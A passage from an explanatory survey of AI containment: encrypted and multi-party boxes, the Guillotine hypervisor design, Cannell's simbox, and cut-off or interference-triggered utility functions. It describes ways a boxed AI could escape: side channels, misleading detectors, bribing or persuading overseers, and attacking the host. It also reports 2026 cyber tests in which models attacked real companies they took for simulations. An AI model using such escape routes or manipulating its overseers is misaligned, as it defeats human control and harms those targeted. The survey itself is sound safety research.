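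Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and Becker, Chong and colleagues put them at about 330,000 in 2026. The December announcement claimed functional correctness for all operations, but the later accounts describe narrower coverage. The proofs cover the core operations that create, run and shut down virtual machines, along with some others. They do not yet cover managing attached devices or handling virtual interrupts, the signals that make a virtual machine stop and respond to a device. Saidi adds that the proofs assume the compiler and hardware are correct.

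The proofs for Amazon's component and seL4 show that a barrier holds, whatever is running behind it. They don't extend to the most ambitious parts of the programme, such as processors that run only code accompanied by a proof, or an AGI whose own behaviour has been proved safe. Anyone can rerun the seL4 proofs. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect its source code and proofs, but until it does, outsiders have to rely on the company's description of what it proved.

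## Hosts designed so that less has to be trusted

The proofs for seL4 and Amazon's hypervisor assume that the processor behaves as its manual describes. Some researchers doubt that this assumption would hold on an ordinary computer running a hostile superintelligence, but think it might on a computer built for the purpose. They want to redesign the host so that its safety depends on fewer components.

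Paul Christiano points out in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) that every computation gives off heat and radiation, and that it is hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. He proposes encrypting the agent so that faults in the machine running it no longer matter. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) leaves the agent unencrypted and puts the software that guards it on separate hardware.

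### Computing on encrypted data

A computer normally has to decrypt data before working on it. With fully homomorphic encryption, it calculates on the encrypted data and produces an encrypted result without having the key. The cryptographer Craig Gentry showed in 2009 that this is possible.

A toy version can add two secret bits, *a* and *b*, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. The owner of the bits tosses a coin twice to get two key bits, *k* and *l*, and gives an untrusted computer only the masked values *a* + *k* and *b* + *l*. The computer adds them:

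(*a* + *k*) + (*b* + *l*) = (*a* + *b*) + (*k* + *l*)

The owner knows *k* + *l* and subtracts it to get *a* + *b*. The masked bits give the computer no information about the secret, because each was equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret was.

This mask fails for multiplication. The product of the masked values is *ab* + *al* + *bk* + *kl*, and the owner can't remove the middle terms without already knowing *a* and *b*. A scheme that can both add and multiply bits can carry out any computation of fixed length, because those two operations are enough to build every logic circuit.

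One simple scheme does both with whole numbers. The key is an odd number, say 1,001. To encrypt a bit, the owner picks a small number that is odd for 1 and even for 0, and adds a random multiple of the key. Two encryptions of 1 might be:

- 5 + 37 × 1,001 = 37,042
- 3 + 52 × 1,001 = 52,055

To decrypt a number, the owner measures its distance from the nearest multiple of 1,001 and checks whether that distance is odd or even. The sum of the two numbers above is 89,097, which is 8 more than a multiple of the key. Since 8 is even, the answer is 0, as it should be for 1 + 1. Their product is 1,928,221,310, which is 15 more than a multiple, so the answer is 1. The computer got both results without knowing the key. An attacker could easily guess a key this small, so practical schemes use much larger numbers.

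The small number, called the noise, grows with each operation. If the computer squares the product, the noise rises from 15 to 225. If it squares the result, the noise reaches 50,625, which is 426 less than the nearest multiple of 1,001. Because 426 is even, the owner reads 0 where the correct answer is 1.

Gentry's remedy is bootstrapping. The owner encrypts the old key under a new one and gives the result to the computer. The computer then runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using the noisy number and the encrypted old key as inputs. This produces the same bit encrypted under the new key, with only the noise that the procedure added. A scheme that can run its own decryption procedure and one further operation before the noise becomes too large can keep computing indefinitely. The whole-number scheme needs some changes before it can do this.

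The computer running an encrypted program can't read the data, so it has to compute both branches of a condition, whereas an ordinary program would test the condition and follow one. The sequence of operations is therefore the same for all data, as in part (c) of the Game of Life proof.

### Christiano's cryptographic box

Christiano wanted to get a safe AI from an unsafe one. He imagined that researchers could automatically check whether an AI was "certifiably friendly" but didn't know how to build one, so they would ask an untrusted AI to design it. He later added that the method is a general quarantine and would also suit problems with a unique, checkable answer. It works as follows:

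1. The experimenters encrypt the AI's code and all the data it will need. They keep the secret key away from the machine that will run it.
2. The machine runs the encrypted AI for a set time. The AI leaves an answer, also encrypted, of a length fixed in advance.
3. The machine deletes the AI.
4. A checking program, the arbiter, examines the answer while it is still encrypted and produces one encrypted bit, for pass or fail.
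5. The holder of the key decrypts that bit. After a fail, nobody decrypts anything else.
6. After a pass, the machine runs the newly designed AI under encryption, and the key holder decrypts only its output. If the problem was an ordinary one, the key holder decrypts the answer.

An agent's simulated world would have to run under the same encryption, so that the agent's actions and observations never appear in readable form.

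To break out of an ordinary host, an agent has to put particular bits where faulty code will mishandle them. An encrypted agent can still compute those bits, but the machine's memory holds only their encrypted form, which depends on random numbers the agent doesn't know. The machine also performs the same operations whatever the agent computes, so the agent can't control which operations it performs.

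Christiano argues for this by contradiction. If the agent could make the machine crash, overheat or send a signal noticeably more often than a harmless encrypted program of the same size would, an observer could tell the two programs apart by running them and watching the machine. But a secure cipher makes it infeasible to distinguish two encrypted programs without the key, so the agent can have no such effect. The only assumption about the machine is that its physical behaviour does not amount to a computation powerful enough to break the cipher.

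Unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, this argument covers every channel, including radio emissions, faulty memory chips and unknown bugs in the operating system, without anyone having to list them. The kernel, the hypervisor, the drivers and the graphics processor are no longer part of the trusted computing base for confinement, but they still have to work properly for the answer to be correct.

### The cipher, the key and the arbiter

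The cipher is one of three things that stay in the trusted computing base. Gentry's scheme is secure only if a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard to solve. Nobody has proved that it is. Many schemes also give the computer a copy of the key encrypted under that same key, which seems safe but is hard to prove safe.

If someone broke the cipher, Christiano's proof would fail, but the agent would not necessarily escape. The person who broke it could read the agent's data, but the machine would keep adding and multiplying numbers without interpreting them. To exploit the machine, the agent would probably need to know which encrypted numbers were in memory, and therefore which random numbers the experimenters had used to encrypt the agent. Confinement may therefore require less of the cipher than privacy does, although no proof would support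 confinement once the cipher was broken.

The key is harder to protect, because somebody has to use it to get any result. Christiano warns that calculations with the key typically leak some information as radiation, which a powerful enough AI might recover from extensive sensor data, so he suggests doing them on a quantum computer. He adds that for a formal proof of security, the experimenters would have to shred the key and then use another cryptographic technique to reveal the final message. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* proposes keeping the key usable but dividing it among custodians so that, for example, any five of nine can communicate with the AI. If they notice bad behaviour, they destroy enough pieces that nobody can assemble the key again. The paper's listed limitations include that a thief could collect enough pieces and that an AI could defeat the cryptography.

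Commercial users of this encryption have the same difficulty. According to *Does FHE deserve this much attention?*, many blockchain systems use it to avoid relying on trusted hardware but still rely on committees to manage the key and decrypt results. One reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that a curious key holder could decrypt a rejected answer, and wanted a cipher that could decrypt only answers that had passed the check. Without such a cipher, the fourth premise, that nobody opens the host, depends on the key holders.

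Other readers asked why the arbiter would be safer from a superintelligence than a human guard. Christiano replied that the AI can only send the arbiter a fixed-length string of bits, and that the machine deletes the AI before the arbiter reads the string. The arbiter can also be simple enough for people to prove how it will behave. He thought that even arbiters simple enough to verify in 2010 would be useful. His reply is convincing for an arbiter that multiplies factors and compares the result with a target.

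This approach is much less convincing when the test is whether an AI is friendly. Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that people could verify the friendliness of a mind built by a hostile superintelligence but not build a friendly AI themselves, because the verification would need much stronger proof techniques. Christiano disagreed about the odds but accepted that the weak point was the friendliness test rather than the quarantine. The question of how dangerous a decrypted answer can be falls under the second premise.

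The AI can also refuse to answer. One reader suggested it might do so hoping the experimenters would try again with a similar AI and more resources. Encryption can't prevent this. If the experimenters badly need a pass, even a single bit of output gives the AI some influence over what they do next.

### What encryption costs

Recent work on private AI services gives some idea of the slowdown. These services let customers send encrypted questions to a language model run by its owner. The model processes the question, then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

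*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small model with eight billion parameters, took 94.5 seconds to read 128 encrypted tokens on one Nvidia H100 processor and 25.3 seconds on eight. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports just under 100 seconds for each token the same model writes. At that speed, an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 28 hours.

Without encryption, a processor has to read all eight billion parameters to write one token. Parameters usually take up two bytes each, and an Nvidia A100 can read about two trillion bytes per second, so each token takes at least eight milliseconds. By this rough calculation, the encrypted version takes about 12,000 times as long, which is within the range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 given in *FHE can't save us* (2024), a critique of encryption as a way to contain AI.

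Christiano's box would be slower still. As is usual in this field, Yu and colleagues encrypt the customer's data but leave the model's parameters readable. That protects the customer's privacy, but in Christiano's box the parameters are the agent, so they need encryption too. The machine would then have to multiply encrypted numbers together, which takes a slow extra step that multiplying by a readable number avoids. The simulated world would slow the box further. The Game of Life suits encryption because its program treats every cell in the same way. A simulator of solid objects saves most of its time by ignoring pairs of objects that are far apart, and under encryption it would have to check every pair.

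The technology is improving quickly. An earlier system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a language model much smaller than Llama-3-8B, on an A100. You et al. ran the same encrypted computation on an A100 in 24.6 seconds. Another speedup of that size would still leave an agent the size of Llama-3-8B hundreds of times slower than normal, and the largest models have at least 50 times as many parameters.

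*FHE can't save us* argues that economic incentives work against such boxes, that a successful one would concentrate a dangerous amount of power, and that they are unlikely to arrive in time to matter. A commenter on *AI safety bounty for practical homomorphic encryption* thought even a tenfold slowdown would be hard to accept and preferred protection against side channels with much less overhead. The commenter also expected widely deployed AI systems to cause serious trouble before an AI used in such a limited way could transform anything.

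These are strong objections to encryption as a general way to run AI. They matter less for a single experiment with a short, checkable answer, where the experimenters might be willing to wait months. Encrypted computation is currently too slow for an agent that has to learn by living in a detailed world for a long time.

### Splitting the computation among several parties

Terrisse, who has worked on cryptographic boxes for AI since 2023, objects that homomorphic encryption is slow and depends on unproved mathematics. The encrypted data still contain the agent, so an observer with unlimited computing power could extract it. Terrisse first hoped to solve both problems with an encryption scheme for quantum computers, but found that it leaked information about the program it was supposed to hide.

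In July 2026, Terrisse proposed using secure multi-party computation instead, a technique that two groups of cryptographers discovered independently in the 1980s. It divides the data among several computers so that no single computer holds anything meaningful.

A small example uses the numbers 0 to 10, and counting returns to 0 after 10. To share the secret 3 among three computers, the experimenter picks a random slope, say 5, and draws the line 3 + 5*x*. The computers each receive one of the line's values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 2 and 7. One value reveals nothing about the secret, because exactly one line fits that value for each possible secret. Any two values determine the line and therefore the secret, which is the line's value at *x* = 0. The experimenter shares a second secret, 2, in the same way with the line 2 + 4*x*, so the computers receive 6, 10 and 3.

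To add the secrets, each computer adds its own two numbers, without needing to exchange any messages. The results are 3, 1 and 10, which lie on the line 5 + 9*x*, and 5 is the correct sum.

To multiply, each computer multiplies its two numbers and gets 4, 9 or 10. The curve through these points has the value 6 at *x* = 0, which is the correct product, but it is a parabola. Finding its value at 0 takes all three points, and after another multiplication three would be too few. The computers therefore have to get back to a line:

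1. They jointly create a random number *r* that none of them knows, and share it once on a parabola and once on a line.
2. Each adds its point on the parabola for *r* to its point for the product. They compare the results and learn 6 + *r*, which reveals nothing about the product.
3. Each subtracts its point on the line for *r* from 6 + *r*, which leaves it with a point on a line for 6.

Addition and multiplication are enough for the computers to run any program of fixed length. Each computer handles only random-looking numbers, whatever the program does. Terrisse concludes, much as Christiano does, that a dangerous program can't make any one of the computers fail, because the failure would reveal something about the program. In this scheme, such a leak is mathematically impossible even if the observer has unlimited computing power.

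Terrisse tested the method on the Game of Life. A large pattern took about one second per time step, only three times as long as without the protection. All three "computers" were lists in the memory of a single program, so the test shows that the arithmetic works but did not cover physical separation or network delays.

Those delays could be long. Terrisse recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, because researchers have confirmed hidden signals from isolated computers at distances of up to 87.5 metres. Light takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and the computers have to exchange messages for each successive layer of multiplications. A program with a billion such layers would spend at least 55 minutes waiting for those messages.

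The three parties running the computers must each follow the protocol, have their own source of random numbers and communicate with the others over private links. No two of them may combine their numbers. With more parties, the method can tolerate any group smaller than half combining theirs. Yu and colleagues chose homomorphic encryption for their own system partly because the alternatives need heavy communication or a third party that won't collude.

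For an AI box, a single company that ran all three computers would in effect hold the key. Splitting the computers among independent companies would require each to help run an AI that none of them could inspect. An accidental radio signal between two of the computers would have the same effect as collusion. Terrisse suggests metal cages, signal jammers and underground sites to block such signals, but acknowledges that some get through the cages. Writing about the quantum version in 2023, Terrisse gave superintelligences a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw even in a box that thousands of cryptographers considered perfectly robust.

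### Guillotine

Guillotine is a design for a host that could run large models at closer to normal speed. Mickens and colleagues, computer scientists at Harvard and Princeton, assume that the attacker is a fully trained model already in use, which may try to study the sandbox to learn how to escape, or to improve itself without limit.

On an ordinary server, the hypervisor and its guests take turns on the same processor cores. Both leave traces in shared components such as caches, and these traces can leak information through side channels. Guillotine gives the model and the hypervisor separate cores and memory, with no wiring from the model's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

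The hypervisor's cores, however, have private connections to the model's side that let them pause the model, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, erase traces left in its processor or switch it off. They also lock its memory so that the model cannot create or alter machine code.

The model communicates with the outside through ports, each of which gives it access to one particular device. To send data over the network, for example:

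1. The model writes a request in a small area of memory that both sides can use, and sends an interrupt, a signal that asks a hypervisor core for attention.
2. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable.
3. If so, that core operates the network device itself.
4. It puts the result in the shared area and sends an interrupt back.

A hardware filter limits the rate of these interrupts so the model can't overwhelm the hypervisor. The ports also let the hypervisor record everything that goes in or out.

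| Part of the design | What the agent can no longer reach or do | What still has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cores and memory | The hypervisor's memory, and side channels through shared cores and caches | The chip's wiring and manufacture |
| Locked machine code | Adding new machine code while running | The memory controls, and the programs loaded at the start |
| Ports | Direct control of networks, disks and graphics processors | The code that reads requests and operates the devices |
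| Small, verified hypervisor | Software errors that the proof rules out | The specification and everything the proof assumes |
| Network identification | Connections to models on other Guillotine hosts | Certificates, and caution on the part of outside computers |
| Physical disconnection | All network links, once the switch has worked | The switch, and a timely decision to use it |

The hardware also simplifies the software. The hypervisor doesn't have to share one processor among several guests or imitate interrupts for them, a task that Amazon's proofs do not yet cover. Mickens and colleagues recommend formally verifying the hypervisor and cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible.

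The graphics processor is harder to deal with. It does most of a large model's calculations, but the model may use it only through a port, so the hypervisor has to operate it. The trusted side therefore includes the complicated driver software that worried Babcock and colleagues in 2017. Mickens and colleagues do not explain how anyone would verify that software, or how much the model would slow down if the hypervisor had to supervise all its work on the graphics processor.

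The lock on machine code also doesn't stop an agent from writing a program as data and having an already loaded interpreter run it, which is level four on Weissman's list. To prevent this, operators would have to remove such interpreters or restrict what they can do.

### Isolation levels and the people who set them

Guillotine has six levels of isolation:

1. **Standard:** the model can receive any input and send any output that the rules above allow.
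2. **Probation:** the hypervisor restricts the ports or records more of what the model does.
3. **Severed:** the model can't use any port, but its cores stay on so that the hypervisor can examine them.
4. **Offline:** all the cores lose power, and a mechanism disconnects the network and power cables in a way that staff can reverse.
5. **Decapitation:** the mechanism damages the cables, so that somebody has to replace them before the model can run again.
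6. **Immolation:** fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the machines and the systems that support them.

The hypervisor can request stricter isolation but can't relax it. Relaxing isolation takes the agreement of at least five of the seven human administrators, while three are enough to make it stricter. An agent would therefore have to win over five administrators either to gain more freedom or to block stricter isolation, since with only four on its side, the other three could still impose it. The hypervisor and the administrators' control console exchange regular signals. The system goes offline if these signals stop or if the hypervisor detects certain errors in its own operation.

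Mickens and colleagues still rely on a detector to notice when the model is misbehaving. They treat the detector as a black box and include it in the trusted computing base. They mention several existing techniques it could use, such as filtering inputs and outputs or changing the model's internal calculations as they happen. But if the detector misses a well-disguised attack, the model stays at the standard level, where it can still communicate with the outside.

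The detector also increases the attack surface. It has to read the memory and messages of a model that may be hostile, and if the detector is a large neural network, nobody can verify it the way they could verify a small hypervisor. An agent that couldn't reach the hypervisor's memory might still produce data that misleads the detector.

The rest of the trusted computing base consists of the chips, the hypervisor and the physical switches. Mickens and colleagues, who describe the administrators as partially trusted, want tamper-resistant chips and regular inspections, partly because a model might persuade technicians to add new hardware. They also want laws that require potentially dangerous models to run on such hosts and reduce the legal liability of companies that comply.

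Guillotine is a 2025 research workshop proposal with no prototype or measurements, and no working version appears to have followed by October 2026. Work on the related problem of preventing theft of a model's parameters shows how far current hardware is from the design. The protections overlap because an agent copying itself elsewhere also has to get its parameters out.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists gaps in the AI processors now on sale. Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for instance, depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate their memory and check their code. Commercial security models also exclude physical attacks, and current systems can't stop an attacker from extracting data by combining operations that are each permitted. A Guillotine hypervisor that judged each port request separately would have this last weakness too.

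*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists a tamper-resistant processor among the things researchers still need to develop. The processor could only run finished models, and their parameters would sit in memory that can be written just once. The paper also calls for an interface that limits how fast information can leak out, much like Lampson's upper limit on bits per second, and finds no established body of research on how to build one for AI. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, hardware security features take years to develop, and customers can influence them only while manufacturers are still designing the chips.

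## Agents that do not know about the host or do not care about it

Some researchers propose changing the agent rather than relying on a purpose-built host to withstand its attempts to break out. An agent that doesn't know computers exist can't plan an attack on one, and an agent that wants nothing outside its simulation has no reason to attack. If either condition held, a host with ordinary flaws might be good enough.

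### A world without computers

Jacob Cannell, in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022), proposes withholding the knowledge. "LOVE" stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment", and a simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a simulated world for testing whether a design for an AGI is aligned. By alignment he means how far an agent steers the world in the direction that other agents would choose. A full test would work like this:

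1. Designers build a world with only primitive technology. Magic takes the place of advanced technology, so the agents still have something powerful to discover.
2. Agents grow up there. They learn to talk, cooperate and compete, and most of them never leave.
3. One agent eventually wins enough power to decide the fate of the world. It might have to choose between bringing all the others back to life at the cost of its own and ruling forever without them.
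4. Human judges score the choice, using tools that let them inspect the agents' thoughts. The agents never learn their scores.
5. If a design does well in many such worlds, its developers train a new agent of that design in the real world.

The losing agents could also act as judges. The developers would copy them out at the end and ask which of several finished worlds they would like to live in.

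Cannell gives several reasons why the agents would not escape. They would lack ideas, such as computation, that they would need even to suspect a simulation. Their senses would fit their own world, so an agent raised in a cartoon would find our world as hard to accept as we would find one with four dimensions of space. High intelligence would not make up for this, because he thinks a mind's abilities depend on what it has had the chance to learn. If Einstein had been raised in a village around 400 BCE, he would more likely have become a farmer, though at best he might have become a Pythagoras or a Plato. Containment is also easier than in an ordinary sandbox, which has to hold malware written to escape, because the developers of a simbox design the agents and the box together.

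He dismisses the idea of an agent that wakes up and hacks its way out as "just bad sci-fi". He worries more about religion, because an agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour after death has a selfish reason to behave well, and the judges could not tell whether it was really kind. Most human societies have developed such a belief, so the designers would have to give their world a philosophy without divine judgement, perhaps one modelled on Confucianism.

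An agent that doesn't know about the host can't plan an attack on it, but an unhackable host also has to withstand accidents. A learning program could in principle find the Super Mario trick by trial and error, without knowing what a console is. A simbox may encourage such discoveries, because its designers want the agents to investigate magic, and a bug in the simulator would look like more magic to an agent that doesn't know it lives in a program. An agent that found a bug might crash the simulator or overwrite part of the host's memory, though it would probably struggle to use this to escape, because it wouldn't know what it had changed.

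### Agents that have read the internet

The design does not suit agents trained on internet text. Cannell thinks a moderately superhuman agent that had absorbed much of the internet could be difficult to contain, and that even if it were contained, its awareness of simulations could spoil the test, so he advises against trying. He estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took in the equivalent of about 5,000 years of human experience during training. Removing every mention of computers from that much text would be very hard, because so much modern writing refers to them or assumes the reader knows about them.

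Cannell thought the kind of network behind GPT-3 was unlikely to lead to AGI without major changes. He expected future agents to learn from experience in a particular environment, more like a child does. But the leading agents of 2026 are still language models, trained on text that discusses sandboxes, virtual machines and AI safety tests.

Language models used to run the simulation could also expose agents to outside knowledge. Cannell's simplest simbox is a text adventure in which a language model describes what each agent sees, and he expects similar models to help generate the more elaborate worlds. These models can write about computers, and a single mention by a simulated character could introduce the idea to an agent, so the developers would have to filter everything the models wrote. Cannell also suggests that people might enter the world as avatars to guide the first agents, and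 they too could reveal outside knowledge.

A simbox mainly tests a design, so the developers still have to train a new agent to get something useful. Cannell estimates that this adds about one training run. The new agent would learn from the real world, so it would have the knowledge that he wants to keep out of the simbox. The developers would be assuming that a design that produces kind agents in a fantasy kingdom will also produce them in the real world.

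### Realistic tests and sealed tests

How well that assumption holds depends on how closely the simbox resembles our world. *Blog post review*, a detailed assessment of Cannell's proposal, identifies this as the proposal's main difficulty, because a more realistic test makes it harder to keep the agent from breaking out. The reviewer, who had been pessimistic about containing AGI, found the simbox promising but gives several examples of the conflict between realism and containment.

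A simulated village would probably expose many kinds of psychopath, but only a larger society would show how an agent treats outsiders. In a world with few resources, an agent might be less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world seemed to have vast resources, an agent might try to build a planet-sized computer, which the simulation could not support. The simulation would then have to shut down, or the agent might notice that something was wrong.

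Cannell replied that a simbox should have "dualistic" physics, in which minds are not made of matter and no object can compute. Most of the computing power would then go into running the agents' minds, and the designers could add large crowds of simple background characters with little extra computation. This prevents the planet-sized computer, but it also removes some of the most important temptations a real AI might face, such as copying itself, rewriting its own program or taking over more processors. Cannell suggests magical equivalents for some technologies, such as resurrection for uploading (copying a person's mind into a computer), but acknowledges that uploading may be harder to imitate in a world without computation.

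Dualistic physics also means that the agent's mind runs alongside the simulator, usually on graphics processors, so the trusted computing base still includes the drivers and machine-learning libraries that worried Babcock and colleagues.

The agents may also be too alike. Cannell calculates that 1,000 graphics processors could run between 100 and 1,000 agents at normal speed or faster, but only if the agents share most of their skills and memories. The reviewer expects this similarity to conflict with the need to test many different kinds of mind. One commenter on the review argued that the test is useful only if the other inhabitants are intelligent and humanlike, and doubted that anyone could create such minds without first uploading real people.

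The reviewer is fairly confident that researchers could prevent an escape if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen once they traded it off against other goals. The reviewer expects simboxes to fail by default, either because they cost too much to compete with other methods or because developers release an AGI after too little testing.

### Telling a simulation from reality

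Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a capable AI would recognise the real world when it got there. They make this case in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are responding to a plan they have heard from people at AI companies. The developers would train an AI in a series of increasingly large simulations, in the hope that it would mistake the real world for another one and behave well in case its makers were watching. Yudkowsky and Soares think several differences would give reality away:

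- Reality is large and detailed enough to explain how the AI came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. A game like Minecraft does neither.
- Reality reacts intelligently. If a superintelligent AI made a trade on the stock market, a billion trades by human-level minds might follow within a day. Its operators could easily fake a billion simple trades, but not the pattern of an intelligent response.
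- Reality has simple laws. A game looks like a set of arbitrary rules with an AI added to it.

Soares has also described how an AI might test its surroundings by factoring a very large number with the computing power its world appears to offer, then using the factors throughout its later reasoning. If the operators had only made it believe it had found the factors, errors would spread through its thoughts. To keep up the deception, they would have to understand its mind so well that, in his view, they could have built a friendly AI instead.

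These arguments apply only partly to a simbox, because they concern an AI that meets reality after living in simulations. A simbox agent has known only one world and has nothing to compare it with. The reviewer of Cannell's proposal calls the stock market argument far-fetched for such an agent, since even people can't tell a real market from a fake one until they have studied real ones. Gaps in our knowledge of our origins don't make people wonder whether they live in a simulation, and a world with magic could have a coherent creation story.

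An agent that understood computation might still notice some clues to the host, such as that its world has long, arbitrary rules and that nothing in it could have produced a mind. Dualistic physics makes the second clue more obvious, but many people have believed in immaterial souls without concluding that they lived inside a machine.

Cannell accepts that a superintelligence with enough computing power might work out the rough shape of the outside world from a single short life. He thinks this would take about as much computing power as our whole civilisation has, and that people would notice. The reviewer also thinks people should now stop worrying about an AI becoming godlike inside a simulation, because evidence has accumulated that intelligence needs a lot of computing. Another reader objected that an AI which programs much better than people might get far more intelligence out of the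 same machine. They disagree mostly about how capable an agent can become with limited hardware and knowledge, and no experiment has settled that yet.

The available evidence comes from models that know about simulations and tests. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's GPT-5 "sometimes reasons about the fact that it is being tested" and changes its approach.

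In 2026, several models made the opposite mistake, taking real systems for simulated ones. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) describes security tests of Anthropic's models that were supposed to use fake networks but were connected to the real internet. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found evidence that its target was real and carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must still be part of the test. Another model, Claude Mythos 5, considered whether it was on the real internet but concluded that it wasn't, partly because the computer's date was in 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents targeted real people and organisations during cyber tests* says OpenAI had also reported that one of its models believed a real website was part of a simulation.

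These are the developers' interpretations of what their models believed. The UK's AI Security Institute was more cautious about a similar incident in its own tests. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute says it is unclear how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

Models at this level of ability, then, do not reliably recognise when they are acting in the real world. That does not help the plan Yudkowsky and Soares criticise, because the plan needs doubt to make an AI more careful, and the models that mistook real companies for part of an exercise went on attacking them. Tests of alignment can also reach real targets. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports three events in October 2026, involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents in a third-party alignment evaluation probed the research organisation's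 site and impersonated staff, without accessing private data.

### A goal that ends with the simulation

What an agent knows about the host would matter less if it had no reason to escape. In *Decision Support for Safe AI Design* (2012), Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin lets the agent know that it is in a simulation and tries to remove its reasons for acting outside it. He wanted to help designers see what an AI with a given goal would do before they built it. They would run the AI in a model of our world and then explore the recording, much as meteorologists explore a simulated storm.

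A separate program learns the model from a record of people and objects. Other agents of only human-level ability talk to the people, so that the learning program itself never has to act. From the record *h*, it picks the program *q* that makes this product as large as possible:

P(*h* | *q*) × 4^(−|*q*|)

The first factor is the probability that *q* would produce the record. The second, in which |*q*| is the length of *q* in bits, favours short programs. There are 2ⁿ programs of length *n*, so the weights for that length add up to 2ⁿ × 4⁻ⁿ = 2⁻ⁿ, and the total over all lengths does not exceed 1. A program ten bits longer than its rival is chosen only if it makes the record more than a million times as likely. Hibbard proves that a finite computation can find the best program, and that the learning program will report it accurately and do nothing else. He leaves open how to do this on a practical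 computer.

The AI under study then acts in the simulated world. A utility function *u* gives each history of its actions and observations a score between 0 and 1. The agent chooses actions by calculating values:

*v*(*h*) = *u*(*h*) + γ × max *v*(*ha*)

*v*(*ha*) = Σ ρ(*o* | *ha*) × *v*(*hao*)

Here *ha* is the history *h* followed by the action *a*, and *hao* adds the next observation *o*. The first line is the present score plus the value of the best available action, discounted by a factor γ less than 1. The second averages over the possible observations, weighted by their probabilities ρ.

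Hibbard requires that *u* depend on the simulated history and equal zero for every history longer than a cut-off time T. Every history longer than T therefore has a value of zero, since all later scores are zero too. The value of a history *h* that ends at T is just *u*(*h*), whatever the agent does next. One step earlier, an action matters only through its effect on the score at T. The same reasoning extends back through every earlier step, so nothing that happens after T can affect any of the agent's choices.

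The cut-off addresses a problem that arises because the simulated world resembles ours. The agent may learn from the simulated world that people have built a system for testing AIs and that it is inside that system. If its utility depended on the real world, it might try to manipulate the people who watch the recording. Even if its utility depends only on the simulation, it could try to bribe them by writing a message in the simulated world, promising to act for them in the real one if they change the simulation in its favour.

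Suppose T is step 1,000. If a user reads the agent's offer at step 400 and accepts, the agent can get high scores for the remaining 600 steps, so the offer is worth making. Hibbard therefore forbids anyone to look at a simulation until it has finished, when anything the users do for the agent comes too late to count. This rule also needs the cut-off, because without it users who read the offer after step 1,000 could restart the simulation and give the agent high scores in later steps.

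Simulations that run at the same time create another problem, because the users could carry messages between them. Hibbard finds it hard to see why an agent would try to influence a later simulation, but he does not claim to have resolved these issues completely. He considers the users the greatest risk, since they may be tempted to modify the system to act in the real world for them.

The cut-off also makes the agent behave less realistically toward the end, when it stops caring about the future. Hibbard recommends setting T later than the period of interest. How much later depends on the discount. If γ is 0.99, for example, events more than 460 steps away would carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight in an endless simulation, so users could ignore roughly the last 460 steps.

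The design does not remove every reason to attack the host. Hibbard acknowledges that the agent could still want to act in the real world if doing so raised its score in the simulated one. An agent that took over the host at step 400 could improve the simulated world directly, without having to bribe anyone. The Super Mario AGI in Babcock and colleagues' example broke out for a similar reason. Hibbard's design therefore still needs a host that the agent can't break before the cut-off.

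### An agent that stops when its world misbehaves

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong designed an agent that would stop valuing the simulation once something outside had interfered with it. He points out that security models, such as a sealed box, are only approximately true of a physical machine. The rules of a virtual world, however, are exactly true inside it as long as the program runs correctly. His agent knows those rules, which also cover its own workings, and considers two hypotheses:

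- H₁: the rules are entirely correct.
- H₂: random bits in the virtual world sometimes flip.

It also has a button that sends a signal to the experimenters and ends the virtual world. The agent tries to maximise

*u*\* = *r*ᵀ × ((*u* | H₁) + (2 | H₂))

In this formula, *u* is a score between 0 and 1 for what it achieves in the virtual world, T is the time at which it presses the button, and *r* is slightly less than 1. The vertical bars mean "given", so the agent receives *u* if the first hypothesis is true and 2 if the second is. If it gives H₂ a probability of *p*, pressing the button at time T is worth

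*r*ᵀ × ((1 − *p*) × *u* + 2*p*)

If H₁ is true, waiting can increase the agent's reward, because it can use the time to raise *u*. If H₂ is true, its reward is fixed at 2 and shrinks with every step, so it should press at once. An agent that trusts its world therefore works on its task, and one that becomes suspicious enough shuts itself down. Seen from outside, a flipped bit means that the real world has affected the program and it is not running as it should. An agent that suddenly acquired abilities its rules could not explain would also become suspicious.

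When the agent stops depends on how well the task is going. Suppose *r* is 0.999, *u* has reached 0.5, and the agent compares pressing the button now with pressing it one step later. If the next step would add 0.01 to *u*, the agent carries on until it is about 83 per cent sure of interference. If the next step would add only 0.001, it stops once it is 20 per cent sure. A lower *r* makes the agent more cautious but also less patient. At 0.99, it would press the button even if it suspected no interference, whenever the next step added less than about 0.005. Armstrong says the formula could probably be improved and may involve unfortunate trade-offs.

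His design deals with the attack that Hibbard's leaves open. If the agent rewrote the virtual world from outside, it would break the world's rules, and *u* would no longer count. But the reward for interference is 2, while the reward for the task is at most 1. If the agent came to think that its own actions could cause interference, it would have a reason to attack the host to cause some and then press the button. The experimenters would then lose their results.

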